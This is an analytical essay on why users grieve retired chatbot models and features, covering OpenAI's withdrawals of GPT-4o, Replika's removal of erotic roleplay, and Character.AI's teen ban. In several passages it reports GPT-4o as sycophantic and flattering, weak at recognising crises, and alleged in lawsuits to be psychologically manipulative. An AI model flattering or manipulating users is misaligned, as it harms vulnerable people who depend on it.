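Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5. An automated scorer rated the empathy of all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115).

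The models did differ on safety. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. People who found GPT-4o warmer were unlikely to notice this weakness, since few would have tested it.

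Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember GPT-4o's best moments, because its replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's. This is possible, but the variation was mainly in how well GPT-4o recognised crises. Its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, with a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied the most, but it inspired no comparable campaign. Keeman and Keeman answer that o4-mini was aimed mainly at developers, so fewer people got to know it in conversation.

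The study is fairly weak evidence that the protesters were mistaken. The first author's company makes the automated scorer, and no person rated the replies. All three models scored near the top of the scale, where differences are harder to detect, and the study didn't test the full GPT-5. More fundamentally, the scorer measured only whether replies recognised and validated a person's feelings. Someone who missed GPT-4o's jokes, or its readiness to agree with them, might well have described that as a loss of empathy too.

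### Model, persona, shared history or app

Even people who were clearly attached to "4o" may have meant different things by that name: the model itself, the persona they knew through it, their history with it, or the app where they talked to it. A company can separate these. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that a companion's memory mostly sits outside the model. Software stores information about the user and supplies what seems relevant when the model writes a reply. A company could therefore replace the model and keep the shared history, or delete the history and keep the model.

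*This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the continuity of a character from the continuity of whatever bears it, and suggests that a relationship with an AI may depend on either, both or neither. A user who would be content with any model that talked like GPT-4o cares about the character, while one who would reject even a perfect imitation cares about the bearer.

Some #keep4o protesters did identify their companion with the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai thinks this view was typical, and that it explains why so few protesters talked about moving their companion to another service. Wu similarly found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. But anyone who had already moved a companion successfully had little reason to campaign for the old model, so this view was probably less common among users with companions than among the protesters.

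Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely analysed around 800 posts from five Reddit communities about chatbots and AI companions. Many of the writers distinguished their companion from the technology behind it. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, referring to another companion service. Others used old chats, character descriptions and prompts to transfer what one called the companion's "essence". Some complained that the ordinary chatbot kept interrupting and pushing their partner out of character. Only a small minority regarded the companion and the model as the same thing. However, nearly all the posts in the pool the researchers sampled came from communities for Character.AI and Replika, apps built around characters, so people who met their companion in ChatGPT may see things differently.

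Moving a companion to a new model does not always work. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who kept a companion through the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and recommended saved conversations, custom instructions and a small daily ritual. Another user knew that some people had managed this, but found their own companions "nothing like themselves" on GPT-5. A third was applying to work a 13-hour shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. The voice also mattered to some people. One complained that the new voice had the wrong pitch and tone, and that the companion speaking in it seemed not to know what their relationship was.

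*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers a possible explanation for these differences. It proposes that people compare a changed companion with the one they remember in three respects: how it looks and sounds, how it behaves, and what they have been through together. People may weigh these differently, so after the same update one person could still recognise their companion while another feels theirs is gone. The paper also suggests that people judge a change differently if they had a part in it. If so, taking away their choice could deepen their sense of loss as well as anger them.

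The prospect of a reversal can make a loss harder to get over. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought their companion could still come back tended to keep trying to repair it. One person described repeatedly loading old conversations into a chatbot, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again", and called the habit an addiction. People who regarded the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. But the researchers only observed what people posted, so perhaps people who were readier to let go found it easier to see the loss as final.

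Each object of attachment calls for a different remedy.

| What the person is attached to | What would preserve it |
|---|---|
| The model | Continuing to serve the same snapshot |
| The persona | Giving a new model the same manner, through training or instructions |
| The shared history | Carrying saved conversations and memories over to a new model |
| The app | Keeping its voices and features, whichever model it uses |

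A company needs to keep an old model running to preserve users' relationships only if those users are attached to the model itself. If most attached users care more about the persona or the shared history, a company could replace its models fairly often without ending many relationships. Attachment would then be less of an obstacle to correcting a chatbot than the #keep4o posts suggest.

But a persona can include the fault that the company is trying to remove. Someone who loved GPT-4o for always taking their side would still have missed it even if OpenAI had moved all of the chatbot's memories of them to GPT-5 and kept the same voice. To restore the old persona, OpenAI would have had to bring back the flattery.

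## GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model prone to flattery, from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. It restored the model for all paying subscribers within five days, then removed it again on 13 February 2026. Users protested both times and posted more the second time, but OpenAI did not reverse the second removal.

### Five days in August

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without warning. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quoted that day's release notes, which listed eight older models that would be removed as soon as GPT-5 launched. If users reopened an old GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 would continue it. Dana (2025), in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, complained on OpenAI's developer forum that customer support had confirmed in writing in June that no existing model would be removed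 after GPT-5's release.

Altman promised GPT-4o's return shortly before noon in California on Friday 8 August, about a day after the removal. He wrote on Reddit that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, could have the model back, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to the Sunday, but Willison (2025) copied the Reddit message within minutes and also copied an X post from that Friday in which Altman repeated the offer.

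OpenAI took longer to restore GPT-4o. Over the weekend, Plus subscribers could find the model by turning on a "show legacy models" setting, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Dana reported that many Plus users, including some in the Czech Republic, never saw the setting, and that on 9 August the model disappeared again even for people who had enabled it. On Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users. VentureBeat listed the plans with access as Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu.

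Free users never got GPT-4o back. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, most of whom paid nothing, so the first removal was final for most people. If GPT-5 corrected a model that flattered people too much, the protest reversed that correction only for subscribers who chose the old model from the menu.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o partly because the GPT-5 launch had gone badly in ways unrelated to GPT-4o's personality. Altman said in the X post that the software choosing between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models had been broken for much of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI could fix that, and it also doubled the number of GPT-5 messages that Plus subscribers could send. Other users had lost a model that their work depended on. Platformer reported that Altman later called it a mistake to withdraw such models suddenly.

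That admission was about how OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. Altman did not say GPT-5 should have been more like it, or that OpenAI would keep the old model permanently. The promises that followed were also about procedure. Altman said users would get "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment in an interview, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He added that OpenAI would not remove all its existing models whenever it introduced a new one.

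### A model that users could choose but not always reach

Less than a month after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI began to limit what subscribers could use it for. On 2 September, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. According to Wu, Turley confirmed on X on 27 September that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a chat about sensitive or emotional topics.

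Some users noticed and started a petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an account of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Turley explained that the switching was a safety measure, and OpenAI continued it. On 3 October, OpenAI said it would instead send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, when the user had chosen a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better. OpenAI said the fast model now handled such questions as well as the slower one, so the petition probably had little to do with the change.

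Routing made the restoration much less of a reversal than it had seemed in August. OpenAI could let a novelist keep GPT-4o for dialogue while giving a person in crisis a model the company considered safer. This made sense if GPT-4o was as unreliable in a crisis as Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations suggest. But people who used GPT-4o as a confidant lost it in the conversations where they may have wanted it most. The router also acted only on messages it classified as sensitive, so it did little to protect users from flattery that built up over weeks of ordinary conversation.

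The protest led OpenAI to restore users' access to GPT-4o, but ChatGPT could still use a different model when users had selected GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's reasons for the second removal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 models. Subscribers had 15 days' notice. They had none before the first removal, but 15 days was still hardly "plenty". After the first removal, Platformer had argued that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another.

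Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. This gave customers who were likely to have built work around the model seven more weeks than individuals who were likely to miss talking to it.

According to the announcement, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users said they needed time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Given these improvements, and with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, OpenAI wanted to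 concentrate on the models that most people used.

The claim about improvements was open to dispute. Altman had recently admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and maths, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It*. The announcement promised further work on creativity and on "overly cautious or preachy responses". Mint quoted a user who called GPT-5.2 patronising and the worst model they had ever seen. OpenAI therefore withdrew GPT-4o once few enough people were using it, even though the replacement did not satisfy everyone.

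### How many people 0.1% was

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for people still using GPT-4o was for a single day. The common estimate of 800,000 people applies that percentage to 800 million weekly users. ABP Live took it to mean 0.1% of the people who used ChatGPT that day, which would be a smaller number because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than over a week. OpenAI's announcement gave neither a daily nor a weekly total, but if 400 million people used ChatGPT on a typical day, 0.1% would be 400,000.

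That figure could still understate how many people relied on GPT-4o. Someone who used it only on Sundays would be missing from six of the week's seven daily counts. If users came and went like this, 400,000 daily users might easily mean 800,000 weekly users, and the common estimate would happen to be right. Nobody outside OpenAI can give a much more precise number than several hundred thousand.

The percentage is also low partly because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Protesters pointed this out immediately. One user quoted by ABP Live said usage had fallen only because OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 the default and put GPT-4o behind a paywall. According to 量子位, a petition launched on 2 February said ChatGPT had kept moving people to GPT-5 for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

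These objections are fair. In August, Altman said that usage would determine how long OpenAI kept GPT-4o, but OpenAI controlled much of what affected it. The figure doesn't show how many people would have picked GPT-4o if both models had been free and equally easy to find.

However, GPT-4o's earlier popularity was also weak evidence of what users preferred. Willison noted in August 2025 that many people had stuck with it because it was the default and the menu of alternatives was confusing. When OpenAI changed the default, most of them evidently switched to the new one. Even among subscribers, who could return to GPT-4o with a few clicks, probably only a small percentage did so on a given day. Many others may have preferred GPT-4o, but not enough to keep selecting it.

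### What the protests changed

The August protest got GPT-4o back for paying users and delayed its retirement by about six months. OpenAI says it also influenced the next two models. The company has an obvious motive to tell angry customers that it listened, but the new style controls do address what many of them had complained about.

By comparison, the February protest seems to have failed. Wu found that posting under #keep4o rose quickly after the announcement, peaked around the retirement, and stayed high for some time afterwards. An older petition to keep GPT-4o passed 20,000 signatures. 量子位 reported that people posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and filled the comments on a livestream with Altman. OpenAI still retired the model on the date it had announced. On 28 February, a little over thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside the company's San Francisco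 headquarters. One of them later wrote that they had made their demands and left with nothing.

The February protest was busier than the one in August but achieved less. The number of posts may be misleading, since a few hundred determined people can write a lot of them. More importantly, OpenAI had already dealt with the complaints that were easiest to satisfy by repairing GPT-5, releasing two successors and giving at least some notice. People who would accept only GPT-4o probably made up a larger share of the protesters than in August. This group felt strongly but was smaller, and OpenAI had no alternative to offer it.

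They could also cost OpenAI less than the August protesters might have. If 800,000 people had used GPT-4o, all on the $20 plan, and all of them had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month. The real loss was surely smaller, because many people threaten to cancel and then don't. OpenAI has not published how many cancelled.

So the protests delayed the correction for a small group of users but did not prevent it. If GPT-4o was harming some of those users, the delay exposed them to it for another six months, although routing will have reduced the risk somewhat.

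The effect on later models could matter more, because hundreds of millions of people use them. If OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more flattering to make them warmer, the protest would have weakened the correction for everyone. The retirement announcement gives no sycophancy scores for either model, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Two updates are some evidence that OpenAI was not simply making its models more like GPT-4o again. Three days before the retirement, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone "more measured and grounded", according to its release notes. In March it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which seem designed to keep a conversation going.

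### The lawsuits

OpenAI also faced pressure to withdraw GPT-4o. In November 2025, two legal groups sued the company on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI earlier that year. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility in that case and argued that, to the extent that anything could be called the cause of Adam's death, his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it.

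On 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against the company, including the Raines', so that one court would handle the steps before trial, such as the exchange of evidence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arose from GPT-4o.

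In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week that month. These counts may overlap, and not every new complaint is about GPT-4o, so they can't reliably be added to the original 13. The families' cases were still in progress at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, so the claim that GPT-4o caused these deaths remains an allegation.

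The timing suggests that OpenAI may have retired GPT-4o because of the lawsuits, since a company accused of selling a dangerous product has good reason to stop selling it. At least one person at OpenAI also wanted the model gone for safety reasons. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

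But OpenAI's announcement does not mention the lawsuits, and it retired several other models on the same day that had not drawn similar ones. It also kept GPT-4o available to developers and to organisations with custom GPTs, which suggests that its only aim was not to stop people from using the model. The lawsuits probably made OpenAI less willing to restore GPT-4o a second time, but low usage and the cost of maintaining old models might have been reason enough not to.

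Keeping a model can also be expensive. Users who wanted GPT-4o back could threaten OpenAI with cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity, while the families could sue for damages. A company considering a reversal has to take both groups into account, even if only one is getting attention on X.

### What remained of GPT-4o

After February, people with some technical skill could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers connect their software to its models. But on 17 February OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version closest to the one ChatGPT users had known. It later scheduled the oldest dated snapshot, from GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024, for withdrawal on 23 October 2026. 量子位 reported that other snapshots remained.

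The approaching October date revived the campaign, which was trending on X again eight months after the retirement. The petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by 11 October. By then some campaigners had stopped asking OpenAI to put the model back in ChatGPT and were instead asking it to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded, and that the campaign's only success had been the model's return in August 2025.

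### Later retirements

OpenAI has continued to retire models and features, usually with more notice than it gave GPT-4o's users. In May 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90. The table shows what happened when it tried to remove GPT-4o and some other models and features.

| What OpenAI planned to remove | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Restored to subscribers within five days |
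| Standard Voice, September 2025 | 30 days | Kept, but now due to go on 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Removed on schedule |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days | No reprieve in OpenAI's release notes up to August |
| Standard and Advanced Voice, December 2026 | About a month | No reprieve reported |
| GPT-5.6, December 2026 | About a month | Date unchanged as of 26 November |

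Only one protest after GPT-4o's return seems to have reversed a decision. OpenAI had planned to replace ChatGPT's older voice mode, Standard Voice, with the more expressive Advanced Voice. Users objected that the new mode sounded flat or overacted. One had used a Standard voice named Cove for over a year and described it as one of the most comforting parts of ChatGPT. On 9 September 2025, Turley announced that Standard Voice would stay while OpenAI addressed some of the complaints about Advanced Voice, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*.

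The reprieve lasted 15 months. OpenAI now plans to remove both Standard and Advanced Voice on 11 December 2026, leaving only a newer mode called Live. TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* describes the people complaining as a small but very vocal group, and reports OpenAI's claim that nearly all users have already moved to Live. OpenAI treated Standard Voice much as it had GPT-4o. It kept the old version when people protested, worked on the replacement, and tried again to remove the old version once few people were using it.

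The latest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to subscribers on 9 July 2026 and plans to retire on 23 December, after 167 days. Users have asked the company to keep it in hundreds of posts on X and Reddit, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). Some users say that the GPT-6 models summarise too much and lose nuance when they write, and others find GPT-5.6 more reliable for cybersecurity. Blake (2026) also reports in *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* that fans consider the replacement inferior.

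Some of the complaints are about attachment rather than quality. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* describes one user who felt they were losing a friend and another who used the model as a creative partner in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. People on Reddit suggested that OpenAI keep older models available and charge extra for them if necessary. They argued that moving their documents and settings to a new model would not reproduce the conversational rhythm they were used to.

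OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as a model for complex work such as coding and research, and people had less than six months to get attached to it. Some users will apparently mourn a model even if it lacks GPT-4o's personality or long run as the default. OpenAI replied that it generally retires models once they are two generations old, to free computing power for newer ones.

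## Companion apps: Replika's removed feature and its return

OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general assistant, which some people used for companionship, whereas Replika, an app from the American company Luka, is sold as a companion. Each user chats with their own companion, also called a Replika, and about half of users have a romantic relationship with it. In early 2023, subscribers paying up to $19.99 a month could also flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companion through a feature called erotic roleplay.

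On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the authority gave Luka, Replika's developer, 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Companions that had engaged in it the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

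Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. They were so distressed that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka responded by letting anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companion, including its erotic roleplay.

### Two sets of rules for one app

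The offer let someone who had joined in January have the old Replika back, but not someone who joined in April. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a relationship science review of chatbots, says that Replika removed the feature "temporarily", which was true only for users who were eligible for the offer.

The cut-off date makes more sense as a way to separate users who had lost the feature from those who had never had it than as a response to the authority's complaint. Many in the first group had also paid for the feature and could demand their money back. By date alone, a 15-year-old who had got past the age check in January qualified for the restored feature, while a 40-year-old who joined in April did not. Luka therefore had to rely on its new age checks to keep minors out.

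This arrangement preserved more of the correction than a complete rollback would have, because nobody new could join the exempt group and it could only shrink as people left the app. When OpenAI later restored GPT-4o, it instead limited access to paying users, so anyone willing to subscribe could still get the old model.

Despite the offer, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and Replika was still unavailable in Italy in September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). In other countries, Luka could give its older users what they wanted, but the regulator decided whether Italians could use the app at all.

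### How much users expected to grieve

De Freitas and colleagues asked whether losing a Replika is like losing a person or like losing a favourite product. In their first study, 101 users from Reddit's Replika communities rated eight relationships, ranging from a stranger to a close relative, for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated their Replika above everything except a close family member, including a close friend.

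These were unusually devoted users. Most had monthly subscriptions, and they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suspected that these users were more reclusive than average. The result shows that such relationships exist, but it is weak evidence about typical Replika users.

The second study asked 120 users to imagine that their Replika, their pet and five other things had ceased to exist. They rated how much they would mourn each one and how much less meaningful life would be without it. The average mourning score was 64.0 out of 100 for a Replika, compared with 46.6 for a favourite brand and 74.8 for a pet. Replika scored closer to the pet than any other product they rated.

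However, users expected about as much disappointment and frustration from losing a Replika (74.9) as from losing a favourite app (75.4). This is evidence that disappointment is different from grief, which people would probably feel only for the companion. But users were predicting their feelings, and people who have just been asked about a pet's death may use the word "mourn" more readily.

Psychologists also disagree about what to call these bonds. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on a review of 12 studies which concluded that the studies had not shown true psychological attachment to robots and chatbots, or a distinct behavioural addiction to them. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, another review, says the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AIs as a clinical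 disorder. But a company deciding whether to restore a feature still has to deal with users' grief, whatever psychologists call it.

### What users posted after the removal

For their third study, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after.

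That sixfold increase exaggerates how much the mood changed, because people were also posting four times as often. The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. In an expanded version of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, the share rose from 13% to 38%, according to Harvard Gazette. The later figure is the same in both versions but the earlier one differs, perhaps because the researchers changed how they classified posts.

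The removal very probably caused the rise. No comparable rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022, or after Replika introduced a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023. In the 2026 version, the share of negative posts was elevated on 29 of the 30 days after the removal, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

The posts contained ordinary consumer anger as well as grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software labelled as sad and found that 40 expressed sadness about losing a Replika completely. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was only 0.65% of the total. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Some people surely wanted both their companion and their money back, but a refund could have satisfied a customer who only felt cheated, and Luka would not have had to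 restore anything.

The 2026 version also examines how ChatGPT users on Reddit reacted when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% and peaked immediately. It then fell faster than it had for Replika, but stayed above its old level for all 30 days. Posts about Replika expressed mostly sadness, while anger and surprise were more common in posts about ChatGPT.

Infobae links the difference to advance notice, since OpenAI had announced GPT-5 beforehand and Luka had said nothing. But OpenAI had not told people that GPT-4o would disappear the day GPT-5 launched. The recovery may also have been faster because OpenAI restored GPT-4o to subscribers within five days, while Replika's users waited seven weeks. Or ChatGPT users may have had less to lose. A comparison of two cases can't separate these explanations.

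The Replika posts can't show whether restoration helped, because even the longer set ends almost three weeks before Luka made its offer.

### Whether the old version undoes the harm

De Freitas and colleagues therefore tested the offer in an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Everyone imagined that the company had just updated their companion. Some read that it behaved exactly as before, and others that it had turned cold, lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that users could return to the original companion. The table gives their average mourning scores, out of 100.

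| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When the company offered people their old companion, mourning after a cold update fell by almost 12 points. People whose companion hadn't changed scored 8.5, about 42 points lower than those who got the cold update without the offer, so the offer removed a little over a quarter of the increase. But it slightly increased mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed, possibly because it made them suspect a change they had not noticed.

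The researchers attribute these results to "identity discontinuity", the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. Research on human identity suggests that a change in someone's morality or personality disrupts this sense of sameness more than a change in their memories. If the same is true of companions, carrying over every saved conversation would do less to preserve that sense than keeping the companion as warm as it was.

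The option to go back seems to have helped by making people less inclined to think that the original was gone. De Freitas and colleagues had instead expected people to still perceive a loss but mourn it less. They revised their analysis after seeing the data, so the explanation should be tested again. Even with the option, people rated the cold companion's identity as much more disrupted than that of an unchanged one, at 70 out of 100 against 23.

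These figures measure the comfort of having the option to go back, not the effect of going back. The participants were imagining a companion that was still cold, and someone who returned to a familiar Replika might have felt much better than a score of 39 suggests. But participants also learned about the option at the same time as the update. Replika's users spent seven weeks not knowing whether they would get one, and Luka's offer came too late to prevent their distress during that time.

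Restoration may also leave people feeling less secure than they did before the change. Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff analysed 1,131 posts from a Replika forum and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. People who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. Anyone who got their Replika back in March 2023 had just learned how much control Luka had over it. However, the survey found only an association and did not follow people through a restoration.

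On this evidence, Luka was able to reverse the change to Replika for its earlier users, but not fully. Nobody knows how far the reversal fell short, because finding out would require asking the same people how they felt before the removal, during it and after they had their companions back.

### When an improvement feels like a loss

The last experiment in the 2024 paper shows that a company can also cause grief by improving a companion. Another 302 companion-app users each imagined one of three updates. The first changed nothing, and the second made the companion much better at understanding emotional expressions and staying on topic. The third, inspired by the film *Her*, let the companion talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them.

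Participants agreed that both new versions were more capable. Average mourning was 13.9 when nothing changed, 21.4 with the better conversationalist and 40.0 with the companion that loved hundreds of others. Even the purely technical improvement made the companion feel less like the one they knew, but it caused little grief.

So the quality of an update does not determine how much users will resist it. A company may have little trouble fixing a companion's memory or comprehension, but if it stops the companion from flattering its user or claiming to need them, it changes the relationship, and people may grieve even if they accept that the new version is better. However, the scenario with 600 lovers is extreme, and no company is likely to announce such an update. The experiment shows that this kind of change can hurt people, but it doesn't measure how much a typical safety correction would.

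### A shutdown with no version to restore

The developer of Soulmate, another companion app, shut it down completely but told users beforehand, which gave them a chance to say goodbye. The notice also gave a researcher named Banks a chance to study them. According to Scientific American, Banks saw people discussing the coming shutdown online, obtained university ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request for participants.

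Banks questioned 58 users in the days around the shutdown, and most experienced it as a literal or metaphorical death. They knew they had been talking to software, but by Banks's summary, they considered their feelings about the connection real even though the connection itself might not be.

Most of them coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, often after discussing the situation with the companion. They could not return to Soulmate, but not all of them accepted losing the companion. Replika's users had no chance to prepare because the change came before any announcement. If people can take a persona with them, permanently closing an app may do less damage than suddenly changing one that stays open.

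This comparison is tentative. People who volunteer for a study of companion loss probably care more than most, and a copy made from a saved persona may not feel right. Some Soulmate users may also have postponed their grief by rebuilding their companions, like the people in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues who kept trying to repair a lost companion.

### A restriction that Character.AI kept

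Character.AI, where people create characters and chat with ones that others have made, banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand and business*. It did not reverse the ban. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several lawsuits from families who said that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

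The ban seems to have held as company policy. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and agreed in December to sell the app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs. The buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. This makes it less likely that teenagers will get their old characters back.

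It is harder to tell whether the ban kept teenagers away from the chatbots. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) cites a court filing by a group of American states that lists more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered with an age below 18. The 2.1 million figure includes accounts whose owners may have stopped using them and misses any teenager who claimed to be an adult, so it can't show how many people got round the ban.

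Character.AI's restriction may have been easier to maintain than Luka's because it affected fewer paying customers. Luka removed a feature for every subscriber to address a complaint about minors, while Character.AI did not restrict adults. The threat of further lawsuits over children also gave Character.AI a strong reason to keep its restriction. If the narrower scope did help, a company can reduce resistance by limiting a correction to the people it is meant to protect, provided it can identify them.

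After the bankruptcy filing, many people posted on Reddit that they were distressed at the thought of losing their Character.AI characters, according to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*. The company says the sale will let adults keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. A judge in Delaware is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

The chat histories are now the most disputed part of the deal. The states object that the histories include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that the contract does not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. They want the court to exclude at least the most sensitive material from the sale. That would protect people's privacy, but users attached to their shared history with a character could lose some of the conversations that made it feel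 like a confidant.

### From attachment to dependence on a platform

Young people's accounts of companion apps suggest how a bond with a character can turn into reliance on the company behind it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them to 3,930 that seemed relevant to teenagers. They extracted 17,053 quotations and grouped them into 53 topics, including comfort, exploring identity, grief, guilt and disruption at school.

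Namvarpour and colleagues trace the bond to three features of these apps. The companion responds to what the user has just said, keeps a history across conversations, and seems to be a distinct individual. The company controls the technology behind all three, so when it charges for better memory, replaces the model or has an outage, a teenager who wants to keep the same companion has to pay, find a workaround or wait. They argue that this turns emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent distress, which matches what Soulmate's users told Banks.

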